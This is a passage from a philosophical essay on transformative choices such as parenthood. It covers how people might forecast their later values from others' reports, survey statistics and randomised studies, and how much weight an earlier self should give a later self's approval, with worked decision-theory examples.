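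Paul accepts that a person can rationally choose not to swim with hungry sharks, although being attacked would be a transformative experience. *Transformative experiences, rational decisions and shark attacks* discusses this concession. Friedman points out that someone who has never been mauled might, for all he knows, find it ecstatic. Nobody takes this possibility seriously, so it is unclear why a prospective parent should be unable to form a preference just because she, unlike most parents, might not fall in love with her child.

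One difference is whether the range of possible values includes the value of the alternative. Suppose staying out of the water has a utility of 0 and a shark attack might have any utility from −100 to −60. The swimmer can decide without knowing where in that range the attack falls. But if staying childless has a utility of 6 and parenthood might have any utility from 2 to 9, knowing the actual utility of parenthood could reverse the choice. This explains why the shark case is easier, but it also makes parenthood look like an ordinary case of uncertainty, in which the chooser can ask how likely each value is.

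Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa take this approach in *Expecting the Unexpected*. They argue that resemblances to familiar experiences give people partial knowledge of a new one, and that this is often enough to assign probabilities to how desirable they would find it. In a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, Pettigrew shows how to put such probabilities into the standard calculation. A person who has never eaten Vegemite may be unable to list the tastes it could have, but she can list the utilities it could have for her. The value of an act A is then

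$$V(A) = \sum_{u} u \times p(\text{the utility of } A \text{ is } u)$$

where u ranges over the possible utilities. In Pettigrew's example, these are −100, −50, 10, 20 and 30. If she knows nothing more and gives each a probability of one fifth, eating Vegemite has an expected utility of −18. If not eating it has a utility of 0, she should refuse. Suppose she has evidence that most people like her enjoy it, and she now gives each of the two bad values a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.3. The expected utility rises to 10.5, and she should try it.

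Paul anticipated this kind of reply. She said after her talk that people facing ordinary uncertainty know what the outcomes are worth to them but not how likely they are, whereas people facing a new experience might know the likelihoods perfectly and still not know the values. She agreed that a theorist could list every possible utility and treat the problem as uncertainty about which one is right, but said that the chooser would then face massive uncertainty and even more trouble with authenticity.

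The formula does let a chooser assign a value, contrary to the claim that she can't. But the result is only as good as the probabilities used, and equal probabilities for unknown values may be little better than a guess. Pettigrew notes that it isn't even clear which possibilities should count equally, since there might be one taste with a utility of −100 for her and fifteen with a utility of −50. He replies that this is an old problem about how to assign probabilities with little evidence, and that new experiences do not create it. That seems right, but the prospective parent still needs evidence, and much of it has to come from other people.

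### Predicting with values that will change

Imagining an experience more accurately does not solve the problem of predicting one's later values. Suppose a man correctly imagines how tired he will be as a father and how it will feel to miss a concert because the baby is ill. He still has to predict how much these things will matter to him once he is a father. If what he imagines puts him off, that reaction reflects his present values. Kind suspects that much of her argument also applies to personally transformative experiences, but her detailed argument is about what experiences feel like.

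According to the Stanford entry, Paul distinguishes two ways of thinking about a future self. A person can imagine her present self in the future situation, which Paul calls affective empathy, or she can take up the perspective of her future self, with that self's preferences, which Paul calls cognitive empathy. David Velleman draws a similar contrast between imagining what Napoleon saw at Austerlitz and imagining being Napoleon as he saw it. The Stanford entry also says that Paul thinks a childless person can't take up the perspective of her future self as a parent, because the two selves are too different. According to *Experience Transformation and Imagination*, Paul holds that the earlier self cannot foresee the later one "in the relevant first-personal sense".

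Predicting a judgment doesn't require sharing the perspective behind it. Someone who loves steak can predict that a vegetarian friend will dislike a steakhouse without sharing any of the friend's objections. Similarly, the prospective father could ask what he is likely to care about as a parent and work out how someone with those concerns would judge the missed concert. Paul can accept that the father might get this right. Paul (2019) says that telling a woman she will be happier as a mother doesn't give her knowledge of what being a mother will be like. But a forecast of approval can be correct without that knowledge. The fourth premise rules out treating his present reaction to the imagined scene as a prediction of his later one.

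People have some idea of how their values will change, but it may be too flattering. Molouki and colleagues, cited in the Stanford entry, found that people see negative and undesired changes as more drastic than other changes. One explanation is that people expect their future selves to improve, so a change for the worse doesn't fit their picture of who they are. A prospective banker may therefore find it easier to imagine becoming more disciplined than becoming greedier, even if both are equally likely.

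Making a choice can also change what a person values. Crockett pointed out to Paul that people come to prefer what they have chosen, and wondered whether the effect is stronger for epistemically transformative choices. If it is, a chooser could predict that she will tend to favor whichever option she takes. She could then better predict whether she will approve of her choice, but this would help her little in deciding, because it would apply to both options.

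### How wrong people's forecasts are

Psychologists have measured errors in affective forecasting, which means predicting one's own feelings. In a 1998 paper, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to make a considerable difference for the first five years. But the researchers found no reliable difference in happiness between people who had been given tenure within the past five years and people who had been denied it in that time. Gilbert and Wilson attribute the error to people overlooking how good they are at coming to terms with bad news.

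The researchers compared different people, so the result does not show how wrong any one professor was. It also depended on how they asked about happiness. In 2012, Linda Levine, Heather Lench and colleagues argued that people who are asked how they will feel after an event tend to answer how they will feel about it. If researchers later ask how they feel in general, most of them will be thinking about other things, and the forecast will look exaggerated. When Levine's group asked people to predict and later report their feelings about an election and an exam grade, their predictions of intensity were accurate. Wilson and Gilbert defended the original finding in a 2013 reply. Even on their interpretation, the errors concern feelings, as does Mathony and Messerli's meta-analysis of forecasts about transformative outcomes.

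The best-known evidence about values comes from a 2013 paper by Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson on what they called the end-of-history illusion. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 across six studies. In the study of values, participants rated how important things such as success, security and pleasure were to them. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others gave the ratings they expected to give in ten years. The researchers compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered, so that both answers covered the same decade of life. People consistently predicted less change than those ten years older reported. In another study, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years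 ago perform today.

Some of this gap may come from faulty memory, because people can exaggerate how much they have changed. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues checked their results against an American survey that measured the same adults about ten years apart. The change it recorded was closer to what people remembered than to what they predicted, which suggests that the error was in the predictions. But people may misremember their values more or less than their personality. In a 2022 study of personality and life satisfaction, Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found a larger gap among Americans than among Japanese.

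There is also a statistical reason not to read too much into the ratings of values. Suppose a woman knows that the importance she gives to success will rise or fall by one point, with equal probability. Her best single guess is her present rating, so she will predict no change even though she knows she will change. A group of people like her would appear to have the illusion without having made a mistake. The result about bands is harder to explain this way, because someone who expected her tastes to change in an unknown direction should offer less for a future concert by her present favorite.

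None of these studies shows that people can't predict their later values. Someone facing a choice can correct her forecast if researchers have found that similar people, predicting similar outcomes, mostly err in one direction. Suppose people considering a divorce predict on average that their happiness will fall by two points, and it actually falls by one. Someone who predicts a fall of three might reduce her estimate to one and a half, and keep a wide range around it because people differ. If people overestimated the fall as often as they underestimated it, she could only make her forecast less certain.

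Someone who corrects for the end-of-history illusion learns that she will probably change more than she expects, but not in which direction. That is enough for a music fan to offer less for a concert by her current favorite band in ten years' time, even if she doesn't know which band she will like by then. A prospective parent needs to know more, such as whether parents usually come to care less about their careers and by how much. She cannot learn this from studies of how people change over ordinary decades, because they did not isolate the effect of having a child. She would need records of what people valued before and after becoming parents. The first people to receive cochlear implants had no comparable records to consult.

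## Forecasting later values from other people's reports and statistics

A prospective parent who cannot imagine parenthood can still ask parents who are like her how the change went for them. She then reasons about herself much as an outside observer would. She may never learn from them what parenthood feels like, but she may not need to know that to forecast her later values.

### The mystery box

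In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine that Mary, still in her black-and-white room, reads a flyer for a funfair. One attraction is a closet where customers have an experience so rare that almost none of them will have had it before. All of its thousands of customers have said they greatly valued the experience, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, so it would be rational for her to go in.

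The argument separates what an experience is like from how much it is worth to the person having it. If Mary prefers sugar to salt and one of her guards prefers salt to sugar, the same sweet taste is worth more to her than to him. Knowing a taste is therefore different from knowing its value, and someone might learn the value without knowing the taste. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa don't know what extreme torture is like, but they would refuse to undergo it for a couple of dollars, partly because survivors have described how bad it was.

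Behavior can also be evidence, which helps when people can't describe their experience or won't do so honestly. Anyone can see that a dog racing along a beach is enjoying itself, and a lifelong teetotaller can tell from a film that a laughing drunk is having a good time. But it is harder to see whether someone approves of the choice that led to the enjoyment, since the drunk may have promised himself that he would leave the party sober.

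Paul told the three philosophers that she agrees about the closet. But she worries that people often differ widely in how they value a transformative outcome, so a chooser rarely gets unanimous reports, as Mary does. In the simplest mixed case, half the people who eat durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. Mary should then give herself an even chance of liking it, and whether she should try it depends on how she feels about risk.

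Real evidence is usually messier. Suppose a guidebook tells Mary that many people consider durian a delicacy while a minority find it disgusting. Her pen pal calls it the king of fruits, and her guards say it is no big deal either way. She doesn't know how many people the guidebook's writers consulted, whether the majority is 90 per cent or 50.01 per cent, or how much pleasure a "delicacy" gives. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa compare her position to a puzzle of Adam Elga's. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. The puzzle is how confident an onlooker should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Some philosophers (though not Elga) answer that the onlooker should adopt a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The puzzle involves no new kind of experience, so *Expecting the Unexpected* treats the difficulty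 of weighing parents' reports as an old problem about poor evidence. That seems right, though it will not help a prospective parent whose friends give wildly different reports.

With better reports, she could do the kind of calculation that Pettigrew used for Vegemite. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, supposes that 10 per cent of parents give parenthood a utility of 10, 60 per cent give it 3, and 30 per cent give it −12. If someone considering adoption takes these proportions as the probabilities for himself, and is sure that his application would succeed, the expected utility of adopting is

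$$(0.1 \times 10) + (0.6 \times 3) + (0.3 \times -12) = -0.8$$

If not adopting has a utility of 0, he should not adopt, even though 70 per cent of these parents value parenthood positively. A forecaster who asked parents only whether they were glad would miss this, because their answers would not show that the unhappy minority are more unhappy than most of the others are happy.

Reports can also help someone predict what she will prefer. To illustrate Pettigrew's later work, the Stanford entry gives a deliberately oversimplified example in which 95 per cent of new parents would prefer to be childless again, so a person who has a child has a 95 per cent chance of ending up with that preference. She can use this figure without adopting a parent's point of view. Unlike studies of how people change over ordinary decades, it also shows which way her preferences are likely to change.

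### Other people's reports as evidence about oneself

Paul replies that someone who chooses this way gives up authenticity. She warns of a future "determined by Big Data or Big Morality rather than by personal deliberation", and compares the chooser to a person who settles a moral question by adopting the majority's view. In her examples, Sally has always thought a child would make her happy but stays childless because of the data, while Anne has always expected a child to make her miserable but has one because of the data. Paul finds both ways of deciding bizarre.

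Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa don't find Anne's decision bizarre, because she has simply changed her mind about how parenthood would suit her after hearing how it suited others. They suspect that Paul conflates two senses of first-personal deliberation, imagining an experience from the inside and aiming to satisfy one's own desires. They see a plausible link between authenticity and the second, and Anne can aim to satisfy her own desires while relying on what parents tell her.

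Pettigrew offers a way to distinguish Anne from someone who merely follows the majority. Suppose a survey of a large random sample finds that 70 per cent of people assign a high utility to being a parent, and Anne gives herself a 70 per cent chance of doing the same. She then learns that everyone in the sample has drastically different utilities from hers in every other area of life. She should abandon her 70 per cent estimate if she is trying to learn about herself, whereas the discovery would make no difference if she only wanted to go along with the majority.

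According to Villiger's survey, Paul's view implies that a choice is inauthentic if the chooser has not simulated the outcome in her mind, even if she miraculously knows exactly how much she would value it. A forecaster has more reason to worry about Pettigrew's example, which shows that a figure of 70 per cent is useful only to someone who resembles the people surveyed.

### Belonging to an exceptional group

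The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that a chooser often can't know whether she closely enough resembles the people whose reports she relies on. In her example, as the Stanford entry describes it, 50 per cent of people who give birth report that the experience was miraculous. A pregnant woman can't know that it will be miraculous for her, but it seems she can know there is a 50 per cent chance. But suppose that only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural, an injection that numbs the pain, report a miraculous experience. If she is going to decline one, she doesn't know that her chance is 50 per cent. She also doesn't know it if she is undecided, because she can't rule out belonging to the group with the lower rate.

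A reference class is the group whose recorded outcomes supply the probability, and everyone belongs to many of them. The woman in Moss's example at least knows that epidurals matter, but someone considering parenthood may be an exception because of a trait that no one has noticed makes a difference.

Moss combines this point with the view that a person's probabilities can count as knowledge, much as beliefs can, and that only those that do can give her a reason to act. The higher the stakes, the more alternative groups a person has to rule out. Someone choosing between Vegemite and Marmite can rely on what most people like, but someone deciding whether to adopt has to consider whether the figures differ for adoptive parents, for gay men, or for people with as much family support as he has.

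Pettigrew replies that this has little to do with transformative experience. A doctor may know that a treatment cured 98 per cent of trial patients and made the other 2 per cent much worse, yet be unable to rule out that it works less well for patients like hers. He agrees that a person who adopted a group-wide figure, while aware of groups for which it might be wrong, would not know the probability, and he thinks they would not even be justified in using the figure.

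But she doesn't need to rule out the other groups if she can take them into account. Pettigrew imagines a would-be parent who enjoys spending time with his nieces and nephew and is moderately anxious. This man has good reason to think that parents who enjoy being around children value parenthood about as much as other parents do, but that anxious parents may not. He has no figures for anxious parents, so he considers what they might be, judges how likely each possibility is, and averages over the possibilities. If Moss objects that some unsuspected trait might also matter, Pettigrew answers that people can reasonably act on a rain forecast even though nobody knows everything that causes rain.

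Forecasting from similar cases is sensible, and weather forecasters could hardly work any other way. But they can check their forecasts against the weather every day, while a would-be parent gets only one outcome, so his estimate for anxious parents may be little more than a guess.

### From people who chose to people who hesitate

An invented example shows how badly an accurate survey can mislead someone. Suppose that 1,000 people have chosen some life-changing option. They are of two types, which differ in how well the change suits them:

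| | Chose the change | Glad afterwards | Share glad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Type B | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

A researcher who asks all 1,000 people will correctly report that 80 per cent are glad. But type A people were much more likely to make the change, perhaps because they had some sense that it would suit them. Among those who are still hesitating, only 30 per cent are type A. If q is the share of type A in a group, and each type would react as it did before, the expected share who would be glad is

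$$0.95q + 0.20(1 - q) = 0.20 + 0.75q$$

For the people surveyed, q is 0.8 and the result is 80 per cent. For those still hesitating, q is 0.3:

$$(0.3 \times 0.95) + (0.7 \times 0.20) = 0.425$$

A hesitating person who doesn't know her type should therefore expect a 42.5 per cent chance of being glad. If she infers from the survey that the odds are four to one in her favor, she will be wrong, even though nobody lied or miscounted.

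Surveying another 10,000 people who made the change would not help if 80 per cent of them were also type A. She would learn far more by finding out her own type, since her estimate would move to 95 per cent if she were type A and 20 per cent if she were not. She might not be able to find out, though, and she might not even know what share of hesitating people are type A. If she could only put the share between 10 and 60 per cent, her chance of being glad would be between 27.5 and 65 per cent. Suppose she would want to go ahead only if the chance were above 50 per cent. Pettigrew describes permissive decision theories that allow an option if it is best according to at least one probability in the range, so they would allow either choice here. Stricter theories allow an option only if it is best according to every probability in the range, so they would allow neither.

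The correction also assumes that hesitating people of type A would react like those who went ahead, but whatever is making them hesitate could also make them less likely to be glad. And it assumes that the researcher heard from everyone. A survey of a congregation about religious conversion, for example, would miss the converts who had already left. Some parents might also hide their regret from an interviewer, or from themselves.

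### When a treatment changes what people want

A randomised trial would avoid some of these problems. If a researcher randomly chose which of the hesitating people in the invented example made the change, about 42.5 per cent of those who made it would be glad. In *Transformative treatments*, Paul and Healy (2018) argue that even such a trial would leave something important unsettled.

Trials exist because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. Researchers therefore ask about groups. They assign people at random to a treated group and an untreated control group, so that the two are alike on average at the start, and then compare their later averages:

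$$\text{average effect} = \text{average outcome if treated} - \text{average outcome if untreated}$$

Researchers can't assign people to have children or fight in wars, so they look for situations that resemble a randomized trial, or compare people who are as similar as possible except for the event. Paul and Healy point out that researchers using either method usually assume that the people who go through the event keep the same underlying preferences throughout.

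The two imagine a trial in which this assumption clearly fails. Psychologists recruit undergraduates, record their views about vampires, and have a vampire bite a randomly chosen half of them. The control group reports no change in preferences. All the bitten students say their lives are richer, and none wants to go back. The bite replaced their human preferences with a vampire's, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they had wanted to be vampires all along and that the bite had satisfied this wish.

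The vampire case is easy because everyone knows what vampire bites do. Paul and Healy's second case is closer to real research on whether studying economics makes people more selfish. In this case, psychologists randomly assign some students to an introductory economics course, and many of them become more selfish. The course may have given them a new preference, or it may have removed whatever had stopped them from acting on a preference they already had. Either way, they would not have become more selfish without the course, and the trial's results would be the same.

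More careful measurement would not settle this. The psychologists could group students by how selfish they were beforehand and randomly choose who in each group takes the course. They might learn that the course affects only people of average selfishness, but they still wouldn't know how. They couldn't rely on the students' own explanations either. A student who says the course helped her think clearly may have been indoctrinated, and one who says it changed her may just be embarrassed about how she used to think.

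Paul and Healy also argue that when a treatment replaces people's core preferences, the control group no longer properly matches the treated group. They compare this to a trial in which an assistant pushes the participants out of a side door and brings in a different group to answer the final questions. Their claim is about the psychological self, and they do not deny that someone who becomes a vampire is still the same person in the ordinary sense. They present the claim as a challenge for researchers to find new methods, not as a reason to stop doing trials.

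This second argument seems too strong if the aim is to forecast what someone will say. The psychologists assigned students at random, so the control group shows how the bitten students would have answered, on average, if nobody had bitten them. A student who is about to be bitten can learn from the trial that she will almost certainly be glad afterwards. She could learn nothing about herself from a trial that replaced its participants with other people.

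Their first argument is more serious because it affects what her forecast is about. Pettigrew argues that a chooser can use other people's reports because they are evidence about her own utilities. If parenthood reveals what people wanted all along, parents' reports may be evidence about a childless woman's present utilities. But if parenthood replaces what people want, the reports are evidence only about the utilities she would come to have. She can predict in both cases that she would be glad, but whether this later gladness could justify her choice is a separate question.

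The ratings may also be hard to compare. If the bitten students rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and the others at 6, the two-point difference is meaningful only if both groups use the scale the same way. A vampire who has discovered new sensory pleasures might reserve the top of the scale for experiences no human has had, so her 8 would represent a better life than a human's 8.

### A stranger's report and a coin toss

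Psychologists have tested whether another person's report predicts someone's feelings better than that person's own imagination does. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) asked women students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a man. Some first saw his profile and photograph, while others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. The abstract lists 25 women, though Time reported 33. According to Scientific American's *Peers Know You Better Than You Do*, the women who saw the rating made half as many wrong predictions as those who saw the profile. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, and their predictions were again more accurate when they relied on a stranger's report. Accuracy improved by 30 to 60 per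 cent, according to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010).

Yet three quarters of the women thought the profile and photograph would have given them the better forecast. If prospective parents have the same bias, they may trust their own picture of family life over what their friends with children tell them, even when the friends' reports would give the better forecast.

Some of the advantage may arise because reports influence the experiences they are used to predict. A woman who hears that someone else enjoyed talking to a man may expect to enjoy talking to him too, and enjoy it more as a result. Similarly, a couple who hear from everyone that having children is wonderful could enjoy it more because they expect to.

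Gilbert thinks that strangers' reports work because people react so similarly. He told Harvard Magazine that if two randomly chosen people ranked all possible human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99 per cent. He grants that the method fails when reactions vary widely, as when people are asked for their favorite number. Reactions to parenthood probably vary more than reactions to a speed date but less than choices of a favorite number. In the invented example above, one glad stranger's report would be a reasonable guide for a type A person and a very poor one for a type B person. A follow-up, *Predicting what we will like* (2015), also found mixed results. A stranger's report was sometimes better than a description and sometimes as good as a friend's advice.

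The speed dates lasted five minutes and presumably did not change the women's values. Gilbert and his colleagues measured how much the women enjoyed the dates, not whether they would approve of having gone, and did not have to decide whose standards to use. Their results give a forecaster good reason to prefer other people's reports to imagination when predicting feelings, but only weak reason to do so when predicting how a parent will judge having become a parent.

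The economist Steven Levitt studied much larger decisions. He invited people who could not make up their minds to toss a virtual coin on his website, on questions ranging from whether to divorce to whether to change their hair color (National Bureau of Economic Research, *To Change, or Not to Change?*, 2016). *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports what happened when the toss favored making a change or keeping things as they were.

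For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, Levitt found that people who made a change reported being substantially happier both two and six months later than people who did not, regardless of how the coin landed. This comparison suffers from self-selection, because people with a better job waiting for them may have been more likely to quit. Levitt largely avoided this problem by also comparing people according to the result of their coin toss. Those whose toss came up in favor of change were much more likely to make one, and were happier six months later, than those whose toss came up in favor of staying as they were. Because the toss was random, the two groups should have had equally good prospects on average.

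Not everyone obeyed the coin, so this difference understates the effect of changing on those who did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of the people told to change did so, compared with 40 per cent of those told not to, and that the first group ended up 0.2 points happier on average. If the coin affected happiness only by getting people to change, and nobody did the opposite of what it said out of contrariness, the whole difference came from the 20 per cent whose decision it swayed. Their average gain from changing was then

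$$\frac{0.2}{0.60 - 0.40} = 1 \text{ point}$$

The calculation says nothing about people who would have quit their jobs whatever the coin said, or about those who would never have quit.

Levitt's participants were undecided, so they are a better reference class for an undecided person than everyone who ever made the change. His result also conflicts with the usual theory of choice, which predicts that people who are evenly torn between two options should on average be equally happy with either (*Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo*, 2020). Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious, and recommends making the change whenever one can't decide.

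This rule is too broad for someone considering parenthood. Many of the important changes in Levitt's study ended something, such as a job or a relationship, while having a child begins something that a parent can't easily leave. The study also followed people for only six months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. Paul and Healy's problem remains too, since the people who changed may have underestimated how well a new life would suit their existing values, or the new life may have given them new ones.

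Measuring happiness six months later doesn't show what people cared about before and after the change. Satisfaction with a decision is closer to approval, but a man may be satisfied that he left his job because he always wanted more time at home, or because leaving made him stop caring about his career. To study later values, researchers would have to ask people before the coin toss what mattered most to them, ask again several years later, and ask separately whether they approved of the choice.

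### Finding enough comparable people

A forecast from other people's reports can succeed only if many comparable people have already been through the change. Before the change, they must have resembled the person making the forecast in whatever affects how it turns out. An outgoing woman who wants to know what motherhood would do to her should look for mothers who were outgoing before they had children, even if they now spend every evening at home.

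The need for a large sample conflicts with the need for a sample of people similar to the person deciding. Suppose that 2,000 parents answer a survey and 70 per cent are glad they became parents. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. A single woman who is thinking of adopting, and who is more anxious than most people, might find that only 20 of these parents were like her when they decided. If 14 of the 20 are glad, the figure is still 70 per cent, but the margin of error is now roughly 20 points. She can use the larger group and risk being an exception to it, or use the smaller one and learn very little. If she knew that anxiety made no difference, she could include calmer parents, but she would need records of many anxious parents to find that out.

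Unlike the first recipients, someone considering a cochlear implant today can talk to many people who have one. But the deaf man in Paul's example would learn little from those who lost their hearing at fifty and wanted it back. He would need to find people who had never heard before getting an implant, who had belonged to the Deaf community as adults, and who had lived with the implant long enough to know what they thought of it. From only a handful of them, he could learn what might happen to him, but not how likely it was. If nobody had lived through an outcome, he would have no reports of it.

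## Choosing whose judgment should count, the earlier or the later

Suppose a childless woman knows, from the agreeing reports of many mothers who were like her before they had children, that if she has a child, she will come to care more about her family than about her career and will approve of having had the child. She still has to decide how much that future approval should count now. In *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, Bykvist (2019) describes the problem as whether to consult her current, career-driven self or the family-oriented person she expects to become.

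A person can't make it a rule to do whatever her later self would approve of, because sometimes no option would qualify. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of Cheragh, who has had a great novel in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and she would regret writing it because the finished book would meet only her old ones. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and regret not writing a book that would have met them. The woman in Paul's talk may have the opposite problem, since she might approve of whichever choice she made.

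### Binding the later self

In Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows he may lose his ideals with age. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tells her that if he loses his ideals, he wants her to think "that I cease to exist". He has a fair idea of what his later self would say, and he wants her to ignore it.

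The Russian can make his case without claiming that he will cease to exist. In a less dramatic example from Pettigrew, Fernando can join a pension scheme that will give 10 per cent of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He can't reverse the decision, and he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. Few people would say that Fernando ceases to exist when he retires, yet he has much the same reason as the Russian to bind himself, because he disagrees with his later self about who should get the money.

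An earlier self has a weaker claim when only the later self's enjoyment is at stake. Pettigrew also imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. It would be silly for him to buy it just because he likes roller coasters today, since he would be ninety when he rode them. Parenthood falls between Erik's case and the Russian's, because it creates another person and also shapes the parent's own daily life for decades.

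The Russian's demand is also hard to turn into a general rule, since everyone's present self is the later self of someone younger. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she has recently lost all interest in music and committed herself to particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. If earlier selves could overrule later ones, her teenage self might have a claim on her choice now. The Russian could reply that his ideals are right, whereas Blandine merely wanted to be a musician. But then his case depends on the merits of giving land to peasants. A young landowner who feared becoming a socialist could sign a similar document to protect his estates, and only an argument about land reform could show that the Russian was right to bind himself and this landowner was not.

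### When later gladness is a good reason

People far more often defer to a later self. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a movie. She realises that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should work. This looks like good reasoning, but a fourteen-year-old thinking of conceiving a child can reason the same way. She knows that she would love the child and be glad to have had him, yet she would be mistaken to conclude that she should conceive now.

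The girl would be glad of her child if she conceived now. But if she waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that one, so the same reasoning supports both options. Harman thinks that the girl can still choose wrongly, though people often say otherwise of such cases. In Harman's view, conceiving now would be unreasonable because the girl's life will go so much better if she waits.

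A woman who had a child at fourteen may accept that things would have gone better overall if she had waited, and still prefer to have had her son. Harman finds this preference entirely reasonable, but she rejects a principle she calls "Reflection for Desires", according to which a person should have a preference now if she reasonably expects to have it, reasonably, later and won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or evaluate them.

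A similar principle may hold for beliefs. If a woman knows that tomorrow, with better evidence, she will think that it rained in Oslo last night, she might as well think so today. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth about last night's weather won't change by tomorrow. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom a person loves, and that changes when the fourteen-year-old becomes a mother and has a son to love.

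So later gladness is good evidence when it comes from the same facts that make the choice a good one. Things will go better if Harman finishes her paper, which is why she should work on it and also why she will be glad. The girl's gladness would come from her love for her child, and she would feel it even if conceiving had been a bad decision. Harman lists several facts that undermine the inference from "I'll be glad" to "I should":

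- The gladness would be unreasonable, as when a drug makes someone delighted with choices that harm her.
- It would result from misleading evidence.
- It would come from love for someone or attachment to them.
- It would come from being unable to identify with the person she would have been if she had chosen differently.

Comparing how glad a person would be after each choice doesn't help much. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely managing and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will love it and find it unbearable to imagine it not existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was sensible. She would be gladder after the worse decision, because people feel more strongly about a child they love than about having been prudent.

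Harman applies the same reasoning to joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. Someone who now enjoys challenging authority might become tougher and more respectful of it, and come to value the change. Her later approval wouldn't show that she should join. A forecast of approval is therefore less useful than it appears, since many experiences that change people's values also give them new attachments or make it hard to identify with who they might have been.

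Parents' reports have the same weakness as evidence. *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* discusses the objection that such testimony is unreliable because parents will be thinking of how glad they are that their children exist. A researcher could partly avoid this problem by asking more than one question. A mother can say that she wouldn't be without her daughter and also that she would advise her younger self to wait five years. The second answer would be more useful to a woman who doesn't have children yet.

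Harman's account works best when there is some independent way to tell which option is better. Most people agree that fourteen is too young to have a child, but they disagree about whether a contented thirty-five-year-old woman should have one. On Harman's account, the older woman shouldn't treat her future love for a child as proof that she should have one, but the account doesn't give her another way to decide.

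In Harman's most controversial example, the right choice depends heavily on that independent standard. She imagines the parents of a deaf baby, who know that if they refuse a cochlear implant, they will come to love the deaf adult he grows into and be glad they refused. She thinks they should choose the implant because she believes that being deaf is considerably worse than being hearing, though she grants that this is disputed. Even if deafness were no worse, she argues, their future gladness wouldn't show that refusing was right, because they would be glad to have their son as he was whichever they chose.

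People who choose on someone else's behalf can make the same mistake. In a paper about nudges, which steer people towards an option without forcing them, Pettigrew discusses a test under which a nudge is legitimate if the person later judges that it was. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected in 2019 that someone may approve only because the nudge changed her values. A government that nudged people into parenthood could then use their approval to justify the nudge. A company faces a similar choice when it decides which approval, earlier or later, an AI system should predict.

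### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew has spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, and *Choosing for Changing Selves* grew out of this difficulty. His answer is to give some say to every self who would exist in an outcome. In simplified notation, the value of an outcome o is

$$U(o) = \sum_{i} w_i\, u_i(o)$$

where u_i(o) is the utility that the person's self at time i gives the outcome, and w_i is the weight of that self. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. The chooser puts U into the ordinary expected-utility formula in place of her present utilities and picks the option that scores highest.

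She keeps her present probabilities, though. Pettigrew defends this by comparing her to someone deciding for a group. The other members have no complaint if he uses the best-supported probabilities, because they all want to get the facts right, but they would have one if he used only his own utilities.

To see how the weights matter, take an invented example with one earlier self and one later self. The earlier self values parenthood at 3 and childlessness at 6. If she has a child, the later parent will value parenthood at 8. If she doesn't, the later childless self will still value childlessness at 6. Let a be the weight on the earlier self, which leaves 1 − a for the later one:

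$$U(\text{parenthood}) = 3a + 8(1 - a) = 8 - 5a$$

$$U(\text{childlessness}) = 6a + 6(1 - a) = 6$$

Parenthood has the higher score when 8 − 5a is greater than 6, so when a, the weight given to the earlier self, is below 0.4. Two women could agree on every number in the forecast and still choose differently if one gives her earlier self a weight of 0.3 and the other gives hers 0.5.

The weight also affects how good a forecast she needs. Suppose she isn't sure that she will take to parenthood. The later parent will value it at 8 with probability q and at 2 otherwise, so the later parent's expected utility is 2 + 6q. If a is 0.25, parenthood wins only if

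$$0.25 \times 3 + 0.75(2 + 6q) > 6$$

which requires q to be greater than about 0.83. Other weights give other thresholds:

| Weight on the earlier self | Parenthood wins if q is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.40 | 1.00, so never |

Suppose other parents' reports gave her an 80 per cent chance of valuing parenthood at 8. She should then have a child if she gives her earlier self a weight of 0.1, but not if she gives it a weight of 0.25. More interviews might move the chance to 81 or 79 per cent, but she couldn't learn from them which weight to use.

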